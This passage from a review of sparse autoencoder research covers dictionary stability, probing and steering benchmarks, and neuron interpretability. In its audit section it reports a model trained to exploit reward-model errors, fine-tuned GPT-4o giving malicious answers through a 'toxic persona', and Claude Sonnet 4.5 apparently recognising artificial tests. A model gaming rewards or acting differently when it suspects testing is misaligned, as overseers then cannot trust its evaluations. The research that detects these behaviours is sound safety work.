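so the share of latents that find something new shrinks towards zero.

One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which only the most common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents found just 3 million features. This split follows from how much each latent lowers the loss. In units of the most common feature's frequency, the $n$-th latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and the first latent for feature $i$ lowers it by about $i^{-1.5}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the two gains are equal when about 97 million latents are on the manifold and the other 3 million each represent a different feature.

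Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders behave this way, since nobody knows $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for a language model. Their experiments give some reason for optimism. When the points on a circle or sphere also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders soon stopped benefiting from extra latents, and real features probably vary in strength too. The earlier study of colour, age and other continuous concepts found many overlapping latents on each manifold, but it did not find that such concepts take up most of a dictionary.

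### The theory of atomic features

The evidence so far suggests that dictionaries change with size, data and seed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, October 2026) argues that these changes are compatible with a fixed set of basic features, called atoms. It assumes that each vector a language model produces is a weighted sum of at most $K$ of $M$ atomic directions, and that different combinations of at most $K$ directions give clearly different vectors.

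Hillar and Sommer had shown that the true dictionary is unique among those with the same size and the same number of active directions. The first theorem of Peng and colleagues allows both numbers to vary. If every combination of $K$ atoms occurs with enough variety in its strengths, no other dictionary of the same well-behaved kind can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ latents active. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents can describe them exactly only if it sometimes uses at least $2K$ at once. Peng and colleagues compare this to choosing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair, but would then need an awkward combination of words to describe a tree on its own.

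Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than $M$, and their reconstructions are inexact. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain atom $i$. A dictionary of $m$ latents whose error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible will contain a close match for every atom with

$$p_i \ \ge\ C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

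where $C$ is a constant. The sum is the combined frequency of the atoms for which the dictionary has no room. An atom that is common enough compared with them would add too much error if the dictionary got it wrong. The theorem also requires that the autoencoder allows $K$ active latents and that no atom always accompanies another. If its conditions hold, larger dictionaries recover more and more atoms and keep the ones that smaller dictionaries found.

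The guarantee is modest. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, the sum is about $1/m$, so the theorem covers a number of atoms proportional to $\sqrt{m}$. A dictionary 32 times as large is then guaranteed to recover only about six times as many atoms. If frequencies follow Zipf's law and there are ten times as many atoms as latents, the sum is 2.3 times the frequency of the most common atom, and the theorem may guarantee nothing. Autoencoders in the researchers' simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees, so the theorem is mainly useful for the predictions it suggests.

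Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. The first prediction is that many latents persist as dictionaries grow. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other matched a direction in each of the five larger dictionaries with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

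Autoencoders trained on different texts also share latents. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of datasets, including a pair in which one dataset drew on Wikipedia and the other did not. For PCA, the median was 1% and the maximum was 15%. PCA is a weak baseline, though, because a small change in the data can rotate components that explain similar amounts of variance.

The third prediction is the most surprising, because it contradicts the usual account of splitting. A general latent that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary is large enough. The latent for words beginning with "a" did this in the Google model. The table gives the share of examples on which it was active:

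| Dictionary size | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionary also had separate latents for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-". Across letter prefixes, places and biological species, autoencoders with 65,536 or 131,072 latents did best at every level of generality.

This result differs from Dorrell's proof that a general latent cannot coexist with a specific one that never appears without it, apparently because the two rest on different assumptions. The proof assumes an L1 penalty, which penalizes every active latent. Peng and colleagues assume a fixed number of active latents, large enough for all the atoms present, so an autoencoder gains nothing by merging "animal" and "dog". Their experiments support this explanation, since the larger dictionaries also had more active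 latents, and the dip at middle sizes vanished when the smaller dictionaries had the same number. The return of the general latent therefore depends on a well-chosen L0 as well as on dictionary size.

The theory also reverses Leask and colleagues' picture, in which the smaller dictionary contains the basic units. They broke a large dictionary's latents into pieces that resemble a small dictionary's latents. Peng and colleagues instead took a latent from their dictionary of 4,096 that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, and rebuilt its direction from separate latents in the largest dictionary. If larger dictionaries contain the basic units, related latents should overlap less as size increases. Among latents for two-letter prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity was 0.14 with 32,768 latents and 0.01 with 131,072. However,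 the number of active latents also doubled between those two sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

The theory's 70% and Paulo and Belrose's 30% conflict less than they seem to, because they are shares of dictionaries of very different sizes. The 70% amounts to about 2,900 latents in a small dictionary, which should contain mostly common features. The 30% amounts to about 39,000 latents in a large dictionary with a long tail of rare features. As dictionaries grow, the number of latents that recur across seeds could rise while the number that depend on the seed rises faster. Paulo and Belrose's data only partly support this explanation. The most frequently active latents appeared in every run, but many seed-specific latents were also active fairly often.

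All three tests used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. Most other studies use hidden states from models that predict the next token, and those states must also contain the information that later layers need for that prediction. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on residual streams next.

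## Task comparisons: concepts known in advance and concepts to be discovered

A dictionary that changes with its size, training text and random seed can still be useful, and many researchers now judge autoencoders by how well people can perform tasks with them. The results depend on whether the user knows the concept in advance. A user who wants to detect harmful requests can collect examples and train a linear probe, so an autoencoder saves at most the work of labelling. But if the user suspects that a model has a fault and doesn't know what it is, they can't label examples of it to train a probe.

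### What labels add

For a known concept, a method trained on labels should usually work better than a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe can use whichever direction best separates the labelled examples, whereas an autoencoder learns its directions by reconstructing hidden states from general text, and the concept may account for very little of the reconstruction error. The encoder also computes its latents from the hidden state, so they cannot contain more information about the concept than the hidden state does, and they usually contain less.

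Reconstruction error does not show which information is missing. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and one autoencoder gets the first slightly wrong while another gets the second wrong by the same amount. Their errors are equal and their L0 can be too, but a probe that uses the first number works better on the second autoencoder's output. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves a general version of this and adds a term to the training loss that preserves the information linear probes can read. On GPT-2 Small, the term reduced the distortion of probe predictions by about 11% without raising reconstruction error. In a single test on Pythia, it did not improve probes that use only a few latents.

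Latents might still have an advantage when labels are scarce. A hidden state in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, so a probe on it has 3,584 weights. With ten examples, that probe can separate almost any two groups perfectly, whether or not they differ in a meaningful way. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights, and if each latent stands for a concept, there are fewer coincidences it can fit.

But choosing the 16 latents also requires labels. If each of 131,072 latents were active on a random half of the examples, about 128 of them would match the labels of ten examples perfectly by luck. Such matches are rarer in practice because real latents are inactive on most text, but they can still occur, so a large dictionary is not automatically safer than a probe.

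### Probing with scarce, unbalanced or wrong labels

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, and whether ChatGPT wrote a text. They took the hidden state of the last token at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and encoded it using Gemma Scope autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million latents. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to them. The competing methods, which worked directly on the hidden state, were a linear probe, a regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour method, decision trees and small neural networks.

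With so many autoencoders and tasks, some combinations will beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared two imagined practitioners, one who has only the baselines and one who can also choose latents. Each picks the method that does best on validation data and then applies it to new examples. The score was the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

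With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner chose latents for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder by cutting the training set to as few as two examples and varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Access to latents did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the labels at random. Because this corrupts the validation data too, they compared one latent-based probe directly with an ordinary one, and again the latents did not help on average.

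Latents also did worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase. This shows that a latent's name can be broader than what it detects, although many of the latents for Claude 3 Sonnet do work across languages. Asking a language model to remove latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.02 to 0.05 on two tasks, much less than the change in text had lowered it.

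An earlier Anthropic study had found a small advantage for latents on a biology-related task. It used each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt instead of its strength at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this on 60 of their datasets, latents beat last-token baselines on 19.6% of them, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the figure dropped to 8.7%. Much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a method that uses the whole prompt with one that uses a single token.

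The two lead authors had changed their minds in the same way. They first published a forum post, as Subhash and Josh, arguing that probing might be a real use for sparse autoencoders. They later added a note that their results had become "substantially more negative" after they improved the baselines.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a closer study of one concept that matters for safety, whether a user's prompt asks for something harmful. They expected latents to do well on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to depend on accidental features of the training data.

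The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The 3,850 test examples came from other datasets and used two jailbreaks and two kinds of harmful-looking but harmless prompts that were not used in training.

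A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latent could not fit the training data. About 20 latents fitted it and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe trained on the full reconstruction was also worse than one trained on the original hidden states, so the autoencoder had lost relevant information, not merely spread it over many latents.

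Smith and colleagues give several possible reasons. The model may not represent harmful intent as a basic concept, in which case the probe combines many concepts and the autoencoder is working as intended. Or the model may represent it as one, and the autoencoder may have failed to learn it. Either way, the latents were not the right tool for this task. This and other negative results led the team to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still considers them useful for exploration.

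Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objects that the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, not how well an autoencoder decomposes hidden states. He thinks the arguments for that idea were weak to begin with, and that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not yield classifiers that generalise better than an ordinary probe. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that slightly worse performance from the latents would have been acceptable, but that a large gap suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concept.

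Another commenter in that discussion points out that the labels reflect a human idea of harmful intent, while the model may use a slightly different one. A latent that matched the model's version exactly would score lower than a probe trained on the human version. Predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test of whether a latent captures what the model uses. This is a good objection to treating probing scores as a measure of truth, but it does not help someone who needs to detect harmful requests as people define them.

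### Named concepts in AxBench

Steering should suit latents better than classification does, because each latent comes with a direction to add to the hidden state. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on both tasks, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published names of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. This would seem to favour the autoencoder.

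For each concept, a language model wrote 72 examples that express it, and the researchers added 72 that do not. The supervised methods trained on these 144 examples. The detection test also included difficult negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in another sense. For steering, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

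$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

where $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. A method therefore cannot score well by making the model repeat the concept's name endlessly.

The main results, averaged over the four layers, were:

| Method | What it uses | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's name | 0.93 | 0.89 |
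| LoRA | Labelled examples | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | Labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | Labelled examples | 0.91 | – |
| Latent chosen by its name | The published name | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Latent chosen with labels | Labelled examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means subtracts the average hidden state of the negative examples from that of the positive ones.

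Using labels to choose the latents removes most of their deficit in detection. The dictionary usually contained a latent that could detect the concept, but choosing by published name selected the wrong one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are poor partly because the automatic names tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. The test is also fairly easy, since counting words does about as well as the best-chosen latent.

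Choosing latents by how well they detect a concept did not improve steering, and the linear probe, one of the best detectors, was a worse steering direction than a latent. A direction that separates two groups of texts well is not necessarily one that the model uses to produce such text. Prompting beat every other method, though it benefits from the model's training to follow instructions.

### Choosing latents by their effect

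Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that researchers had been steering with the wrong latents. Some latents mainly respond to patterns in the input, others mainly change the output, and few do both. In Gemma-2, the first kind is common in early layers and the second in later ones. One latent at layer 8 responds strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no clear effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing from "primary". When a layer 22 latent whose direction favours the word "hair" was turned up to the right strength, the model wrote fluent sentences about hair.

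To find such latents, Arad and colleagues first list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction promotes most. They then give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increase the latent's activation. The latent's output score is the rise in the probability of the most strongly promoted of these tokens, weighted by its rank among all possible tokens. Scoring takes one run of the model per latent and needs no labelled examples, which preserves the main advantage of the method.

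On Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave these AxBench steering scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Latents, as Wu and colleagues measured them | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Latents, as Arad and colleagues measured them, without the filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Latents, with the filter | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

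Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes latents competitive with supervised methods. But at layer 31, three quarters of the improvement was present before they applied the filter, so that part must come from other differences in how they steered. The filter also removes concepts whose latents score badly, while the figures for ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting cover all 500 concepts. The result shows that a researcher can predict which latents will steer well, but not that latents steer as well as LoRA for a concept somebody else has chosen.

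In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the latents' automatic names with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to the latent whose activity best predicted it, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and chose a steering strength for each latent separately. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as the LoRA figure from AxBench, though not as well as prompting. Also checking a latent's effect on the output helped only a little, so a good name was often enough.

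The comparison with LoRA is again indirect, because the tags are simpler concepts than the original ones, and prompting also scored higher on them. The names also now come from labelled data. Jørgensen and Hansen have shown that dictionaries contain better steering directions than AxBench suggested, but the argument that dictionaries don't need labels is much weaker if finding those directions takes thousands of tagged posts. They regard steering as controlled damage to the model and think it is more useful for checking what a latent means than for products.

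Choosing latents for steering remained difficult in later work. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested existing ranking methods and found that adding more top-ranked latents did not consistently improve steering with any of them, apparently because some highly ranked latents have little effect or the opposite of the intended effect. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measured how strongly each latent had to be turned up before the output responded. In a model with 9 billion parameters, 2.7% of the latents at layer 20 and 46% of those at layer 36 produced no response at any strength tested.

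Researchers can also give the autoencoder its concepts in advance. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) assigned ten latents to each visual concept in a set, such as "blond hair". They trained the decoder on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. Swapping one group of latents for another changed the hair colour in all of the more than 50 images they inspected, including combinations absent from training, though it sometimes changed other details too. This method avoids the problem of naming latents, but it cannot find a concept that the researchers left out.

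### Known concepts without usable labels

A person may be able to name a concept but have no data that isolates it. Marks gives the example of a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender, because gender and profession coincide in its training data. Labels for profession cannot separate the two, but a person can read the names of the latents that the classifier depends on and switch off those about gender. Marks thinks most of interpretability's value lies in problems of this kind, and attributes only about 35% of it to discovering unexpected problems.

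In this example, however, deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than it seemed, but says the approach could work where no such shortcut exists. Another researcher doubts that such cases will arise often, because people could create the missing data with the effort they would spend on interpretability. A convincing demonstration would need a concept that can't be removed by deleting words and is hard to isolate with new examples, such as the difference between telling users what is true and telling them what they already believe.

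### Concepts as results

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results concern the wrong kind of task. Researchers supply the concept in probing and steering, but the goal of discovery is to find concepts, so a linear probe, which needs a known concept, is not an alternative. The paper suggests looking for unknown concepts that bias a model's answers, predict health outcomes, or reveal a misleading correlation in an existing predictive model.

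This explains why latents can perform worse than probes and still be useful, but it does not show that they are the best tool for discovery. Researchers can also look for concepts by reading samples of the data, searching it by meaning, or asking a language model what two sets of texts have in common. A plausible name for a latent is also weak evidence of a discovery, because the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues score well on interpretability too. So for each case below, it matters whether anyone tried a simpler method and whether anyone confirmed the finding without the autoencoder.

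### Faults in datasets

CoLA is a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responds to ungrammatical text and looked at the sentences where it differed from the labels. Many sentences labelled grammatical were ungrammatical. As an independent check, they had three language models classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority classification differed from the label for 25% of them. An ordinary linear probe also led them to suspect the labels.

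The latent and the linear probe had about the same overall accuracy, but on the mislabelled sentences the latent agreed with the corrected labels much more often. This is probably because the probe learned from the wrong labels and so reproduced some of the mistakes, whereas the labels were used to select the latent but not to train it.

In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a latent that separated the two with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. It could separate them because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, which the researchers confirmed by counting final characters. A linear probe run over 2.8 million tokens of other text was also most active on punctuation. Smith and colleagues similarly found, from a latent for question marks, that only the harmless examples in their dataset of harmful and harmless prompts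 contained questions. They removed such clues before comparing methods, which also helped the linear probes, so their comparison slightly understates the value of latents.

A probe can therefore reveal the same faults, but its single direction may combine several clues, while latents show them separately. Public collections also make latents easy to look up. As Smith and colleagues note, the latents don't have to come from the model under study, because the faults are in the data. For the same reason, these successes are not evidence that latents match the features of any particular model.

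### Hypotheses from text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, a 2025 paper by Movva, Peng and colleagues, turns this kind of search into a general method called HypotheSAEs. The method starts with texts and an outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. The researchers train an autoencoder on vectors that summarise each text, select the latents that best predict the outcome, and have a language model describe each one. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" is then a hypothesis about what attracts clicks.

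The evaluation compared HypotheSAEs with simpler methods and with ones that need more computation, including some that ask a language model to propose hypotheses directly. On artificial datasets with known answers, HypotheSAEs recovered the right hypotheses more accurately. On real datasets, including speeches in the US Congress, it produced about twice as many statistically significant findings, while using a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models.

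This is the best-supported of the discovery uses, because the test does not depend on the autoencoder. Once a hypothesis is in words, anyone can mark which texts fit it and check whether those texts have the predicted outcome. If a latent is badly named, the resulting hypothesis fails the test. However, some of the researchers behind this evidence also wrote *Position*, which advocates this use. A confirmed hypothesis also shows only that a pattern exists in the texts, not that it causes people to click.

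### Audits of models

Unexpected findings about a model are harder to verify. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study led by Marks at Anthropic, got around this by using a model with a flaw that the researchers had trained into it. They first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors, and it also exploited others that training had never rewarded. Four teams that did not know about this training had to find out what was wrong with the model.

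Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The organisers knew the answer, so they could be certain that the three teams had found it. It is uncertain how much the autoencoders contributed, because those teams could also examine the training data. In a later comparison of techniques, semantic search, which looks for documents by meaning, was a good alternative to autoencoders. Marks concludes that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than researchers had realised. Semantic search would help less if the auditor could not see the training data or if no document described the fault.

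In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to investigate a fault whose cause was unknown. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers compared latents before and after such training and found that several of those that had become more active were related to characters with bad intentions. The most influential, which they called the toxic persona latent, responds in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing its activity made a normal model give malicious answers, and reducing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Its activity also helped predict which models would misbehave.

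The steering experiments confirm that the latent's direction affects the behaviour, but they rely on the same autoencoder. Separate work by Soligo, Turner and colleagues supports the result without using an autoencoder. In a smaller open model, they subtracted the average hidden state for good answers from the average for malicious ones. Removing the resulting direction reduced the misbehaviour, even in versions of the model fine-tuned on other data. So a simple labelled method can find a direction that controls the behaviour once somebody has noticed it. The latents added the explanation that the model had taken on a kind of character found in its training text. References to a "bad boy persona" in the written reasoning of some OpenAI reasoning models hint at the same explanation.

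In pre-release checks described in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used the method to compare latents from different stages of the model's training. Some latents that had become more active related to fake or suspicious content, which suggested that the model had become better at recognising artificial tests. Suppressing such representations made it misbehave more often in some of the tests. Researchers already had simpler evidence that the model suspected it was being tested, because it sometimes wrote so. But they needed the suppression experiment to find out whether the suspicion affected its behaviour.

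In all three audits, the autoencoder helped produce an explanation that experiments or known facts then supported. None of the audits shows that the explanation would have been missed without the autoencoder.

### Choosing training data and browsing concepts

Some uses from 2026 need neither a known concept nor an accurate name. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, used latents to choose 100 examples for teaching a model to follow instructions. They ran a large set of examples through Gemma 3 12B and one of its Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders, and ranked latents by

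$$\frac{\text{average strength} \times \text{length of direction}}{\text{entropy of the strength when active}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the strength is, so the formula favours latents that are common, strong and steady. The researchers replaced one of the top five latents with a random one for variety and kept the 100 examples with the highest average strength on these five.

The results were mixed. The trained models were tested on a set of benchmarks and on how often a language model preferred their answers to those of a reference model. For Qwen 3 8B, a combined score was 20.5 with examples chosen using latents, 18.6 with random examples and 18.9 with the whole dataset. Two other selection methods, which do not use autoencoders, scored 21.7 and 22.6. For Llama 3.1 8B, latents did best of the three selection methods, but the resulting model's answers won less than 1% of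 the comparisons, and random examples gave better benchmark results.

The same four latents ranked highest in both datasets, so the ranking may reflect something common to instruction data, such as its format, rather than what is distinctive about each dataset. Swift and Psounis treat the link between prominent latents and useful training examples as a hypothesis.

Searching a large dictionary for a particular concept is straightforward, but again requires knowing what to look for. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents Concept Explorer, a tool for browsing latents on a map with several levels of detail, where latents with similar descriptions are near one another. A language model described each of 36,864 latents of SmolLM2, a small open model, from the 16 passages that activate it most strongly. Users start with a few representative latents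 and zoom in on the neighbours of any that look interesting.

In a trial, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found groups for punctuation and for symbols used in menus and computer code. Within the punctuation group, they found an unusual latent for dashes and list markers. Such a map makes browsing practical, but it arranges latents by their descriptions, not by their directions or effects, so a wrong description puts a latent in the wrong place. They did not compare the tool with a simple search or measure whether it helps people find more.

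Kantamneni and Engels's results did much to lower expectations for sparse autoencoders. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they still consider it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version, as long as researchers don't confuse that hope with a belief that current ones work well.

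## Studies of rival label-free methods: neurons and written descriptions

Researchers also have other ways to look for concepts without labels. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Goodfire, an interpretability company, returned to the model's own neurons, which are already part of the model and so need no further training. These researchers question whether models mix concepts so thoroughly that a learned dictionary is needed to separate them. Another Anthropic team trained language models to describe hidden states in English, which doesn't require assuming that a hidden state is a sum of a few directions.

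### Whether superposition explains polysemantic neurons

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence that superposition makes neurons polysemantic. Part of that evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019 in the image classifier InceptionV1, where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

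Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with now-standard architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. If the original neurons had mixed unrelated concepts because there were too few neurons, the retrained ones should have mixed them too. Across a 300-fold range of network sizes, smaller networks had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. This is good evidence about InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, which probably have far more concepts to store than a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories.

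*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on the early layers of the original InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the set known from single neurons. It also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. However, a curve detector spread over several neurons need not involve superposition, because a curve at an angle between those that two neurons respond to most strongly could activate both.

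Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gains related meanings during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last meanings would think them unrelated. Under superposition, by contrast, a network can represent any two concepts with the same neuron as long as they rarely interfere. But ruling out superposition would not show that each neuron represents a single concept, because the one-neuron calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows that training can favour mixed neurons even without superposition.

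### What the 90% figure counts

In most current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the hidden state $x$, a gate $g \cdot x$ and a value $u \cdot x$. Its activation is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and it adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. With a gate of 4 and a value of 3, the activation is about 11.8. With a value of −3 it is −11.8, so the neuron adds the opposite of $w$. With a gate of −4, the activation is only about 0.2 in size. The gate therefore largely determines whether the neuron is active, and the value then determines its sign. Each sign is called a pole.

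In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles gives a higher figure than counting neurons would. A neuron that responds to cats on one side and tax law on the other is polysemantic, even though each of its poles has one job. If 10% of poles lacked a single main job, independently of one another, 19% of neurons would have at least one such pole.

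The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. It has one meaning if only strong activations count and several related ones otherwise. The tool can also miscount. It used only earlier text, so it listed some of this neuron's activations as unrelated when the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". Cammarata regards the percentage as a rough guide and thinks the reason meanings share a neuron matters more.

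In 2023, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure. The models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from cleaner neurons.

### Grouping activations by cause and effect

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) define a neuron's jobs by its connections. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. For a given activation, they trace which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons it affected, then group activations with similar traces into "modes". Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect.

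By this definition, a neuron can have a single role even if it responds to texts that look unrelated, as long as the same parts of the network are involved each time. The definition gives little weight to rare modes. For example, one neuron that represents Colorado also has a rare mode for "tornado". Leaving out a rare mode hardly affects a description of the neuron's usual role, but it could matter a great deal to someone searching for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

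AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. Given only the description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom contains anything close to the concept. A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

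Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a control. This control is essential because searching for the strongest activations can make many directions look meaningful.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Since a neuron's output vector $w$ never changes, its output may be easier to name than the text that activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used a tool called the J-lens to translate output vectors into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automated description based on the text that activates the neuron does not mention the name.

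Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and by moving a neuron's output to other layers, where it usually kept roughly the same meaning. They generally had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be stored in a readable form.

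The three studies use such different definitions that their results cannot be combined into one estimate:

| Study | What it counts | What can still count as one job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Main jobs of each pole | Related offshoots, or a different job on the other pole | About 90% of poles have one |
| Tigges and colleagues | Modes with similar causes and effects | Texts that look unrelated but involve the same parts of the network | Most neurons have one mode or one that dominates |
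| Shone and Dunlap | Unrelated concepts added at the same time | Unrelated texts for which the neuron adds one concept | Two concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer |

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* seems to contradict them, reporting that even the neurons most important for a particular concept consistently respond to other concepts too. But the strengths of a neuron's responses to different concepts tend to fall in ranges that overlap little. If a neuron responds strongly to one concept and weakly to another, a study of its strong activations will find only the first concept, while a study of all its activations will find both.

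testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different problem: how readable neurons seem depends on the prompts that researchers use. The original purpose of mechanistic interpretability included explaining and anticipating unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that works on ordinary text may not cover those.

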